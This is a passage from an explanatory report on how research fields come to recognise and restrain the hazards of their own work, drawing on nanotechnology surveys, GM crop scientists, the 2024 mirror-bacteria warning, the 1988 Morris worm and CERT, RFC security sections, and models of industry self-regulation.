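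Another problem with their measure of risk is that three of its six statements are about policy, such as whether nanomaterials should be under strict regulatory control. A chemist who thought a particle dangerous but distrusted regulators would get a middling score. The two attitudes do tend to go together. Johansson and Boholm report that a 2009 study of leading American nanoscientists by Corley, Scheufele and Hu found more support for regulation among those who perceived more risk. Women also supported it more than men did. In a later study, Corley and other colleagues found chemists less favourable to regulation than biologists. We can't tell from these correlations whether fear of a material leads scientists to want rules or a general liking for rules makes them quicker to see danger.

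### Scientists and the public

Distance from the research is not enough to explain concern about its risks, because the public is furthest away but not always the most worried. In *Risks and nanotechnology*, Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007) compared 375 lay people with 46 experts in Switzerland and found the public more concerned. Later that year, in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) reported that scientists in the United States were more concerned than the public about some risks. They asked identically worded questions of 1,015 adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post.

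They asked about seven possible drawbacks. The public was more worried about five of them:

- loss of privacy;
- use by terrorists;
- an arms race;
- loss of jobs;
- self-replicating robots.

The scientists were more worried than the public about the other two, pollution and new health problems. Scheufele and colleagues thought this unusual because scientists had mostly perceived less risk than the public in earlier disputes over nuclear energy and food biotechnology.

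The two surveys disagree partly because they sampled different people. The Swiss survey used a convenience sample of only 46 experts, chosen because they were easy to reach, so a handful of different respondents might have changed the result. Scheufele and colleagues started from more than 90,000 nanotechnology publications and wrote to the roughly 1,000 American lead or contact authors whose work in the field had at least five citations. About 40 per cent replied. This is a much better sample of established researchers, but the published comparison treats them as one group, which may include people who studied the effects of nanoparticles as well as people who made them. We therefore can't tell from it whether the builders themselves were more worried than the public.

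The choice of risks probably matters more. If Scheufele and colleagues had asked a single question about risk in general, the American public might well have been the more worried group, as the public was in Switzerland. People can fear losing their privacy or their jobs without knowing anything about nanoparticles. But they are unlikely to worry about particles in their lungs unless somebody has told them about the possibility, and few people had heard much. Bertoldo and colleagues cite a review of 22 surveys in which just over half the participants said they knew nothing about nanotechnology. Meanwhile, scientists and officials were discussing the toxicology among themselves, with little press coverage.

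The claim about distance needs qualifying, because the people most concerned about a specific physical hazard were close enough to understand the technology, but their job was to study its effects. People further away worried about other things, so opinion polls can be a poor guide to whether a field has a hazard worth warning about.

### Knowledge, stakes and self-selection

Scientists who study a technology's effects may be more worried than its builders because they know things the builders don't. Builders may also be less worried because their grants, patents and salaries depend on the technology. Or the two groups may differ before they enter their fields, if cautious students are drawn to ecology and toxicology while optimists choose engineering.

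What a field should do to notice its own dangers depends on which explanation is right. If builders lack knowledge, a good conversation with a toxicologist could be enough to change their minds. If they are influenced by what they stand to lose, that conversation may achieve little, and it would be better to have people with no stake in the technology assess it. If people choose fields that suit their temperament, neither measure will make builders much more cautious, and it would be better to bring in people of a different disposition.

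A small study of scientists' views on genetically modified (GM) crops is the most useful for telling these apart, because it recorded both training and funding. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists. Each sorted 36 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with only a few places at each extreme, so everyone had to decide what mattered most. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding shared patterns, to group scientists who ranked the statements similarly.

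Two camps emerged. The cautious one stressed how hard it is to predict what GM crops will do to the environment, while the favourable one stressed that the crops are useful and pose no unique risks. The table gives the numbers for the 56 scientists whom Kvakkestad and colleagues could place in a camp.

| Training and funding | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists, public funding | 13 | 0 |
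| Molecular biologists, public funding | 7 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists, some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 15 |
| Conventional plant breeders, public funding | 4 | 2 |
| Other fields, public funding | 6 | 0 |
| Other fields, GM industry funding | 0 | 1 |

All 13 ecologists were cautious, while the publicly funded molecular biologists split evenly, with seven of 14 favourable. Neither group took money from the industry, so funding cannot explain this difference. Among molecular biologists with industry funding, 15 of 16 were favourable, though they had studied similar subjects to the publicly funded ones, which rules out training as the explanation. Both training and funding seem to be connected with scientists' views, at least in this sample, which the researchers assembled by contacting institutions rather than by drawing at random.

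Kvakkestad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of recruitment from the influence of the workplace. Four of the seven cautious molecular biologists with public funding worked on risk at a non-commercial foundation. They may have become cautious there, or the foundation may have attracted and hired people who already were. Similarly, all 11 employees of the GM industry were favourable, but they may have held that view before they joined.

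Their interviews offer some support for the idea that knowledge matters. One camp often felt strongly about a statement on which the other was nearly neutral, but the two seldom took opposite positions. The cautious scientists agreed most strongly that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risks of modern biotechnology, and the favourable ones were close to neutral on this. The statement the favourable scientists agreed with most strongly was that breeders should judge each crop by its characteristics, not by how it was created, and the cautious ones had no strong view about that. People who spend their careers on ecosystems will naturally think of ways an ecosystem could go wrong, though they may not be right about how likely that is.

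Nanotechnologists had few chances to learn from toxicologists. Johansson and Boholm found that the two groups mostly worked in separate laboratories, wrote for separate journals and attended separate meetings. They also cite Emily York, who found in her fieldwork among nanoengineers that students were first introduced to toxicology as a subject for other specialists. An engineer trained this way might never think to ask whether a particle was toxic.

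On the other hand, Beaudrie and colleagues found that experts' views of technological risk in general helped to predict their views of nanomaterials. Temperament may play a part, because knowing what a nanoparticle does to a cell is no reason to be more afraid of unrelated technologies. But years of studying hazards could also make a person warier of everything. All these researchers compared people already established in their careers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question students before they chose a field and again after they had worked in it.

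The evidence is strongest for a difference between upstream and downstream scientists, which researchers have found with several methods in several countries. The evidence for an association with funding is fairly good, although most of it comes from one small study. It is still unknown how much of either is due to self-selection.

### Other people's experiments

Participants at Asilomar in 1975 remarked on a different bias, in which people tended to judge other scientists' experiments risky and their own safe. This evidence is only anecdotal, but if the bias is real, it would also affect scientists who study effects, and a field could not escape it by recruiting more toxicologists.

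Johansson saw toxicologists behave in a way that fits the remark. At one machine, they had to wear gloves to handle the samples but type with bare hands. Changing gloves for each of several dozen samples was impractical, so they wore a glove only on the left hand and called the procedure "the Michael Jackson". But changing a sample took both hands, and Johansson and Boholm note that this inevitably increased exposure to the nanomaterials, which the toxicologist had not considered.

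Scientists who had a laboratory to themselves often worked without protective gear because they trusted their own judgement. The large shared cleanrooms, where people worked beside strangers, had cameras, and engineers could expel anyone who broke the rules.

Some of this confidence may be justified, since a scientist knows what precautions she has taken and can only guess at her neighbour's. But familiarity also makes a hazard easier to ignore, and she may not be able to tell whether she feels safe because of her precautions or because she is used to the hazard. Scientists therefore benefit from describing their plans to colleagues who won't be carrying them out. Janet Mertz did this in 1971 and dropped her plan after Robert Pollack objected, so people can overcome the bias once somebody else has raised the problem.

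### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 a group of biologists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to build. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of DNA and, almost without exception, only one form of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

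The idea that mirror organisms might be dangerous was not new. In 1992 James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, two chemists at Purdue University, wrote a letter responding to an early success in making a large mirror-image protein. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the two chemists pointed out that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack" from normal life, and told would-be makers to expect trouble from the public, politicians and their peers. This warning from scientists in a neighbouring field had no visible effect, and interest in making mirror organisms grew over the following decades.

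In 2019 the US National Science Foundation funded a team to work towards mirror cells. McCarty and Moorhouse put the grant at $3 million, while Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, gives about $4 million for a set of collaborative grants. The team included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, who wanted to understand every step needed to make life. European and Chinese funders had also supported such work.

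Zadeh writes that the team became aware of the danger only around 2024. Adamala told him that the change of mind was "very gradual" and that nobody had simply forbidden the work. By late 2024 worried scientists had been discussing the problem privately for some time. John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute, described it under embargo on a call with a security committee of synthetic biologists. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who was on the call, said she had never seen him really worried before.

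*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) gave the public warning, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. It argued that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Its 38 authors could not rule out lethal infections across many species. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, and that funders should refuse to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged.

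These are mostly questions for immunologists and ecologists, and chemists who can make a mirror protein have no special knowledge of them. The group included experts in immunology, ecology, plant disease, evolution and biosecurity, as well as people who had long hoped to make mirror bacteria. One of the immunologists, Ruslan Medzhitov of Yale, told the American Association of Immunologists' news service (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape could be devastating for the entire world.

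People who study effects seem to have supplied what the builders lacked, which fits the upstream and downstream pattern, though Adamala and colleagues do not say who first persuaded whom. They report that most of the group were sceptical at the start, presumably including some of the immunologists and ecologists. The right training was evidently not enough, and somebody had to put the question to them. People whose job is to look for catastrophic risks also played a part. Zadeh reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which investigated the danger and helped to raise the alarm, receives money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that treats threats to humanity's survival as a priority.

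The reversal is better evidence on the causes of concern than any of the surveys, because the same people held both views. Adamala and her colleague Michael Kay changed their minds after learning something, while their profession and, as far as anyone can tell, their temperament stayed the same. Some signatories were also not inclined to favour restrictions, and wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they were passionate defenders of scientific freedom and seldom called for a ban.

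They also had little to lose. They thought mirror bacteria would bring limited benefits, since other methods could make any useful mirror molecules, and that the organisms were at least a decade away. In 1974, by contrast, Berg's committee asked colleagues to put off experiments that some of them were about to do.

The authors also recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine, the more promising research. One of them, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. Exempting these molecules makes sense because they can't reproduce or evolve, but scientists who judged other people's experiments more harshly than their own would also have exempted them. Oehm says this debate is easier than others because the useful things and the dangerous things are different.

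### Meetings and disagreements, 2025–2026

In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar conference, scientists met there again and discussed mirror life among other subjects. Slides by scientists who wrote the warning, published by the National Academies, quote a news account that "no one argued" that the benefits of mirror life outweighed the risks. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the scientists who wrote the warning reported in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. If so, the field voluntarily stopped this work within a few months of the warning.

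Further meetings took up the harder question of which earlier steps to restrict. One took place at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and others were planned for Manchester and Singapore. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and how it might be governed. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) is the National Academies' record of that workshop. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called on scientists to define clear red lines. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and a 2026 US funding ban covers mirror life.

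David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, expects mirror organisms to be far less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), he argues that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, since short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics should work whichever way an organism's molecules face. The warning cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both sets of results could be right, since different molecules may provoke different responses, but neither kind of experiment involves a whole living bacterium.

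Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks a mirror organism would do badly because it would face many competitors and find little food it could use. He told Zadeh that supporters of a moratorium had not taken this objection seriously enough. Oehm accepts that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than ordinary ones, but argues that their numbers would still increase if almost nothing killed them. Ellington also worries about what else people will prevent by acting 25 years in advance. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who serves on an American commission on biotechnology, thinks mirror life distracts from measurable biological threats and compares the warnings to the boy who cried wolf.

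Other disputes are about where research should stop. According to Zadeh, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has been trying for ten years to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell structure that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could help chemists find new drugs, but Glass thinks it would also bring mirror life much closer. Zhu has warned in *Nature* against hasty bans and against letting anxiety obscure how much is unknown. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. Oehm wants the limit set well short of a living organism, so that a small breach would not be a disaster.

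Zhu has more to lose from a ban on mirror ribosomes than most of the signatories do, so his position fits the explanation from stakes. His stake is no more a reason to dismiss his argument than Coefficient Giving's interest in catastrophic risks is a reason to dismiss the warning. Perrin, Ellington and Zhu all work on molecules, but so do Adamala and Kay, so training alone doesn't separate the two sides either.

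Experiments could narrow some of the disagreement. BBC Science Focus reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others are offering grants to scientists who can find out how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, without making the bacteria or anything close to them. The signatories have committed to reconsidering if the answers are reassuring, but Perrin's main objection will be much harder to defend if they are not.

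## What accidents change: computer networks before and after the 1988 worm

Biologists warned about recombinant DNA and mirror life before either had harmed anyone, so scientists can raise the risks of their work without a disaster to prompt them. Network engineers, by contrast, knew about intruders by 1973 but had no organisation for dealing with break-ins until after the self-copying worm of November 1988.

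An accident makes such a difference, even to people who already knew the facts, because nobody can call the danger hypothetical afterwards. It also affects many people on the same day, so they look for a remedy together, whereas the victim of an isolated break-in may put it down to bad luck. Agencies can justify paying to deal with a problem that they would not have paid to prevent. People who were worried all along can say so without sounding alarmist, as the signatories of the 2014 statement on dangerous pathogens could after that year's laboratory lapses.

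This explanation is an inference from a handful of histories. Computer networks are a good test of it because experts left written warnings long before the worm, and we can compare what happened before and after it.

### Warnings before the worm

In April 1967, before the ARPANET existed, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, spoke at a conference in Atlantic City about computers that many people use from a distance. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), he described how outsiders might eavesdrop, tap wires or steal files, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network.

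That October the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the Defense Department agency that would soon set up the ARPANET, organised a task force on the same problem, chaired by Ware. RAND issued the task force's report in February 1970. ARPA got a new network and expert advice on the weaknesses of shared computers within about a year of each other. But the task force's job was to protect classified information, and the ARPANET carried none. Ware later credited the report with launching computer security inside the Defense Department and, once people could read it, elsewhere.

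In 1972 the consultant James P. Anderson wrote a study for the US Air Force recommending that engineers design security into computer systems from the start. The study also explained how an attacker could seize control of a machine by overwriting part of its memory, and the 1988 worm used a related technique.

Metcalfe's memo of December 1973 is different because he was a network engineer writing to other network engineers. He wrote that people were choosing passwords such as their initials, the name of their computer spelled backwards, or a row of adjacent keys. He also complained of a "lingering affection" for the challenge of breaking into systems, although everyone knew it was easy.

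Apart from Metcalfe, the people giving these warnings mostly worked on defence security, with at least one partial exception. *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967) was written for the same Atlantic City conference by people who built shared computers in an ARPA-funded project at MIT. It called the protection of privacy "a large and intricate problem" in systems that nobody yet fully understood. But the paper was about protecting the users of one machine from each other, which is a different job from protecting a network.

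In *Security and Privacy in the 80s* (1980), Ware judged that progress in computer security had been very slow into the 1970s except at a few defence installations. Companies began to worry after some fires and bombings, and after sprinkler systems drenched a few computers. These incidents got companies' attention when experts had not, but they were a poor guide to what an intruder could do over a telephone line.

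### Why the designers trusted their users

The usual explanation is that the early network was a small community whose members trusted one another. Alex McKenzie worked at BBN, the company that built the ARPANET's first switching computers. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, he recalls that the engineers were mostly working with friendly people who were not trying to break anything. They also thought they were building a prototype and that somebody would later build another network that avoided their mistakes.

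Other designers object to the suggestion that they forgot about security. David Clark of MIT, who oversaw the design of the Internet's protocols for much of the 1980s, told the Washington Post in 2015 that the designers had thought about security but had expected to keep untrustworthy people out. David Crocker, who helped to develop e-mail, told the newspaper that nobody knows how to solve these problems even now, so it is silly to suppose anyone could have solved them decades ago.

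The historian Bradley Fidler calls the story about trusted users incomplete. He told Xconomy that the Defense Department was developing a parallel network for military and intelligence users, who needed a secure one. Engineers began designing its encryption in 1973, the year of Metcalfe's memo, and had it working by 1976. Many people were working on security, but because of the timing, their classified advances never influenced the civilian Internet.

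Fidler's history weakens Crocker's defence but doesn't refute it. Engineers did solve part of the problem in the 1970s, but encryption protects messages travelling between computers and would have done little against the worm, which got in through faulty programs and weak passwords on the computers themselves. Still, preventing weak passwords, such as users' own initials, didn't require a breakthrough.

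Nobody could make them stop, either. ARPA had left security to the universities and agencies that owned the computers, reasoning that they knew best what protection they needed. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the people running these computers were often researchers who did it part-time, and that many were not very concerned about security. Meanwhile, the community was growing too large to rely on mutual trust. A network database listed about 200 computers in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989.

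### The worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a worm that had four ways of getting into a new machine:

- It used a debugging feature in *sendmail*, a program that delivers e-mail, to send the machine commands.
- It sent *fingerd*, a program that gives out public information about users, more data than the program had room for, and so got it to run the worm's own instructions.
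- It guessed passwords, trying blank ones, variations on the user's name and lists of common words.
- It took advantage of "trusted host" arrangements, by which one computer admits users from another without asking for a password.

Morris's purpose is uncertain. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, infers from the worm's design that he wanted to reach as many computers as possible without being noticed. When two copies met on the same machine, one was supposed to quit, but one in seven copies kept running regardless. These copies piled up, sometimes to a hundred or more on a single machine, until the machine could do almost nothing else. The worm did not destroy or alter any files, but computer experts told GAO that a few small changes would have let it erase them.

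Most sites were rid of the worm within two days. University researchers did most of the work of removing it, and had to improvise because nobody knew whom to tell or whose job it was to respond. Many sites disconnected from the Internet to protect themselves, and then had trouble getting the repairs that others were sending out over it. The researchers relied on phoning people they already knew.

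Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The press reported about 6,000. GAO traced this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at MIT. Somebody had then applied that percentage to the whole Internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Orman's estimate of at least one computer in 20 would make it about 3,000 or more.

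Estimates of the cost are less reliable. The head of an antivirus industry group claimed $96 million, which a Cornell inquiry dismissed as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, reported that most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. That figure is probably too low. Two government laboratories told GAO that they had lost $72,500 and $100,000, mainly in staff time, which would leave $27,500 of Spafford's total for everyone else.

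Even on the higher counts, the worm did far less harm than the experts thought possible. Its effect on the field probably had more to do with whom it hit than with how much damage it did. Viruses were already a notorious problem on personal computers. Most Internet computers ran the Unix operating system, and according to Orman, many Unix users dismissed viruses as a matter of poor hygiene among people who swapped games. They could not dismiss the worm this way, because it had attacked their own machines and one of their own students had written it. Spafford called it an "attack from within".

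### Five weeks to an emergency team

The response was quick. On 8 November more than 75 researchers and administrators met at the National Security Agency's computer security centre to review the attack. People from the major sites called for a central place to report problems and get solutions. William Scherlis at DARPA wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts that DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November, and the two agreed to start a team there. On 6 December DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT).

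According to Slayton and Clarke's *Trusting Infrastructure* (2020), CERT received its first call that night. By the end of the week, its manager had found four people to work on it part-time. Some had no experience in computer security and passed technical questions on to people who had some. By 1990 there were ten other such teams, mostly in American government agencies. They formed a network with CERT that later became international.

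This fits the explanation well. Engineers already had some proof in Metcalfe's memo. The worm added an event they had all experienced at the same time, which gave everyone a reason to meet within the week and DARPA a reason to pay. There is also some evidence that the worm made security a more respectable subject. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, Spafford recalls his advisers telling him that applied computer security research had no future. After the worm, he says, many people suddenly realised that they needed a different kind of security. This is one man's recollection, and he benefited from the change, but we would expect this sort of effect.

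Some of the changes that followed the worm had other causes. Firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organisation's computers and the Internet, spread in the 1990s, but Orman found that the engineers who developed them had mostly started for other reasons. One had seen in 1986 what intruders could do, and the Defense Department had planned a filter for its network before 1988. The Internet was also growing so fast that its users would probably have needed something like CERT before long, so the worm may have affected when they got it more than whether they did.

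CERT addressed only part of what had gone wrong. It gave people somebody to call, which they had badly needed on 3 November, but it had no authority over anyone. Slayton and Clarke argue that by then the early network's standards, which were based on trust, were too deeply built into equipment and habits to revise easily, so people set up organisations to keep repairing an insecure system.

Within weeks of the worm, in November and December 1988, intruders broke into several sites through a flaw in a file transfer program. The University of California, Berkeley, which distributed its own version of Unix, had sent out a fix in October. One victim, the Mitre Corporation, had installed it on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders found. Another, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was still waiting for a fix from a different supplier. More than a month after the worm, several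 suppliers had reportedly still not fixed the flaws it had used. One of them told GAO that each fix required about a dozen versions, and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

Much of the discussion was about Morris. People who wrote to an online forum on computer risks were outraged that a student had released the worm, and many called for more teaching of computer ethics. A judge sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine. Punishing one person and publishing codes of conduct were much easier than rebuilding software, but neither protected computers from the next intruder.

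### "Security issues are not discussed in this memo"

Engineers describe the Internet's standards and proposals in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. (Metcalfe's memo was RFC 602.) In the years after the worm, the editors of the series began to require a section on security. *SoK* (2016), a study of insecure protocol design, dates the first rule, which covered full standards, to 1992. In October 1993, a one-sentence rule extended the requirement to every RFC, with no guidance on what to write.

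This rule came years after the worm, and no document shows that the worm caused it, though one participant in a 2026 discussion among Internet veterans thought the worm had made standards writers more conscious of security. The rule still shows what a field may do when everyone agrees that a danger matters and nobody has to change much.

In *Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (2019), Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues analysed 8,437 RFCs spanning 49 years and found the first security section in an RFC from 1990. The whole section read, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." Many authors copied this sentence. In Denny's *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026), Brian Carpenter, formerly of CERN, the European physics laboratory, recalls that they used it "quite liberally for a long time" and that most security sections were very weak for many years.

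Whitaker and colleagues measured the length of the sections but did not count how often the sentence appeared. They also searched for keywords to count how many of ten basic security topics each section mentioned. They took the topics from detailed guidelines published in July 2003.

| Period | RFCs with a security section | Average length of section | Topics mentioned, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
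| Before the 1993 rule | 27% | 39 words | 0.1 |
| Between the rule and the 2003 guidelines | 94% | 170 words | 0.7 |
| After the guidelines | 99% | 324 words | 1.3 |

The 27 per cent is an average over more than twenty years, and in most of those years nobody wrote such a section. The share then rose from zero to over 90 per cent in a single year, before the 1993 rule. Authors had accepted the heading but were writing almost nothing under it. Even in the following decade, the average section mentioned fewer than one of the ten topics.

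These scores make compliance look somewhat shallower than it was, because keyword searches miss authors who use other words and some RFCs raise few security questions. The rule also seems to have done some good. After it, sections grew to four times their previous length, and authors wrote more about security in the rest of the document too. Whitaker and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the rule and how much to growing concern about security in general, or whether longer sections led to safer products.

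The guidelines were not published until 2003, almost fifteen years after the worm. An engineer had drafted some in 1997, but that draft expired. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains that the section is meant to encourage authors to consider security in their designs. It requires them to discuss a list of specific attacks, such as eavesdropping and impersonating one party to another, or to explain why an attack is outside the document's scope.

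### L0pht and the software companies

In May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a group of hackers from Boston, testified to a Senate committee that the country's computers were not safe. Timberg (2015) reports in the Washington Post that they said any one of them could take down the Internet in 30 minutes by exploiting flaws in the rules that direct its traffic. Several of the hackers worked at BBN, which had helped to build the ARPANET, and one was a programmer at the software company Lotus. They testified under aliases, mainly because they feared their employers would fire them.

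By this time CERT was nearly ten years old, but it could not fix the problem L0pht complained about. The hackers told the senators that companies made insecure products because failure cost them nothing. When the hackers reported a flaw to a software maker, its officials often asked whether anybody else knew about it.

Slayton and Clarke give a similar explanation in more general terms. Buyers can see a computer system's new features but cannot easily judge its security, so a company that spends heavily on security will find it hard to charge more. Billy Brackenridge, a program manager at Microsoft in the 1990s, told Timberg that employees whose feature missed the release did not get stock, and that perhaps one or two people there really cared about security.

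The worm had not changed any of this. The universities and laboratories whose staff had spent days cleaning up bore the cost, rather than the companies that had sold them faulty software. Five years after L0pht's testimony, Orman found that CERT's database held at least 200 reports of the type of error the worm had exploited in *fingerd*. Researchers had published at least 80 papers on how to prevent it. Orman wrote that CERT was "powerless to change the way the industry produces software".

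Fred Thompson, the chairman of the Senate committee, said at the hearing that they would have to do something. He later told Timberg that the problem was very difficult and offered no immediate political benefit to anyone. Chris Wysopal, one of the hackers, thinks it may take a historic disaster to force a change, and compares the Internet to the wooden cities that burned until governments regulated building. But Timberg points out that Chicago made its major reforms only after a second fire in 1874, not after the fire of 1871, which killed hundreds of people and left 100,000 homeless.

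In May 2000 another worm, ILOVEYOU, spread through Microsoft's e-mail program and infected an estimated 10 per cent of the world's computers. Several others exploited flaws in the company's products. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that security was now their highest priority, and the company took thousands of engineers off other work to change how it built software. According to Timberg, Microsoft had little choice, because major customers had told Gates they would otherwise take their business elsewhere.

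## What outside scrutiny changes: nanotechnology

Microsoft made security its priority after major customers threatened to leave. Research fields seldom have customers, but governments can fund or forbid their work, and scientists may act early if they think a law is coming. Sydney Brenner made this argument at Asilomar in 1975. Economists have developed it more carefully for companies, and it leads to the prediction that the more scientists in a field fear outside control, the more readily they will restrain themselves.

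Nanotechnology is a useful test of what outside scrutiny changes. Between 2000 and 2004, its researchers faced a best-selling thriller about killer nanomachines, a campaign for a moratorium and questions from legislators, although no accident had prompted the concern. They treated one danger as serious but distanced themselves from another.

### Restraint as insurance

People who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes time and money. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) base a model of self-regulation on this fact. If companies clean up voluntarily, their critics have less to gain from a law and may decide that a campaign isn't worth the trouble. The companies need only do enough to prevent a campaign, which may be less than a law would have required. In this model, companies deter critics by giving them part of what they want, whereas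 a company usually deters competitors by making its market less rewarding to enter.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. But fear of regulation may be only part of the explanation, because members of a conservation group can boycott a company as well as lobby for a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list other reasons a company might pollute less than the law allows, such as avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and frequent inspections.

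The same reasoning applies to scientists, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a law would cost each of a field's ten laboratories R, and voluntary restraint would cost each c. If all ten accept restraint, the chance of a law falls from p to q. This saves each laboratory (p − q)R on average, so the group gains from restraint when (p − q)R is greater than c. With p = 0.5, q = 0.2, R = 10 and c = 2, the saving is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than the cost of 2.

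If each laboratory contributes equally to the lower risk, any one that carries on as before raises the chance of a law by 0.03. The table gives the average cost to a single laboratory.

| What the laboratories do | Chance of a law | Expected cost of the law | Cost of restraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None holds back | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| All ten hold back | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Nine hold back: cost to each of the nine | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
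| Nine hold back: cost to the tenth | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |

The tenth laboratory does best because it gets most of the protection without holding back. Whatever the others do, a laboratory that doesn't hold back avoids a loss of 2 and takes on a loss of 0.3. If all ten reason this way, none holds back, and each loses 5 instead of 4. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the same problem among companies, where the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry.

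Free-riding is less tempting if one reckless laboratory is enough to prompt legal regulation. A laboratory that trusts the other nine to hold back will then do the same, because it would lose 3 and gain only 2 by not holding back. It has to trust all nine, which is easier in a small field whose leaders know each other, as molecular biologists did in 1974.

A funder can make trust less important. Suppose it withdraws a grant worth 5 from any laboratory it catches breaking the rules. Since a laboratory gains 1.7 by cheating, the funder has to catch slightly more than a third of cheating laboratories to make cheating unprofitable on average. The National Institutes of Health had this kind of power over biologists from 1976. A journal can refuse to publish forbidden work, but its editors will usually find out only after somebody has done the experiment, and a company that keeps its results secret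 doesn't need a journal.

### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry adopted a voluntary code with no penalties. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people polled did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

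King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members took on ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to waste handling. Companies had to work on reducing pollution, but each decided by how much. They assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

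To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as expected, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. So were companies that polluted more than their peers. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left. They found no sign that Responsible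 Care made its members better, though the evidence is too weak to conclude that it made them worse.

Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, which would make them look dirtier. The study also measured only pollution, and some of the codes covered other matters, such as preparing for accidents.

Public pressure may have reduced emissions where the code did not. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The same article quotes the industry's reply that it had since modernised the programme and added compulsory security measures, which outsiders would verify.

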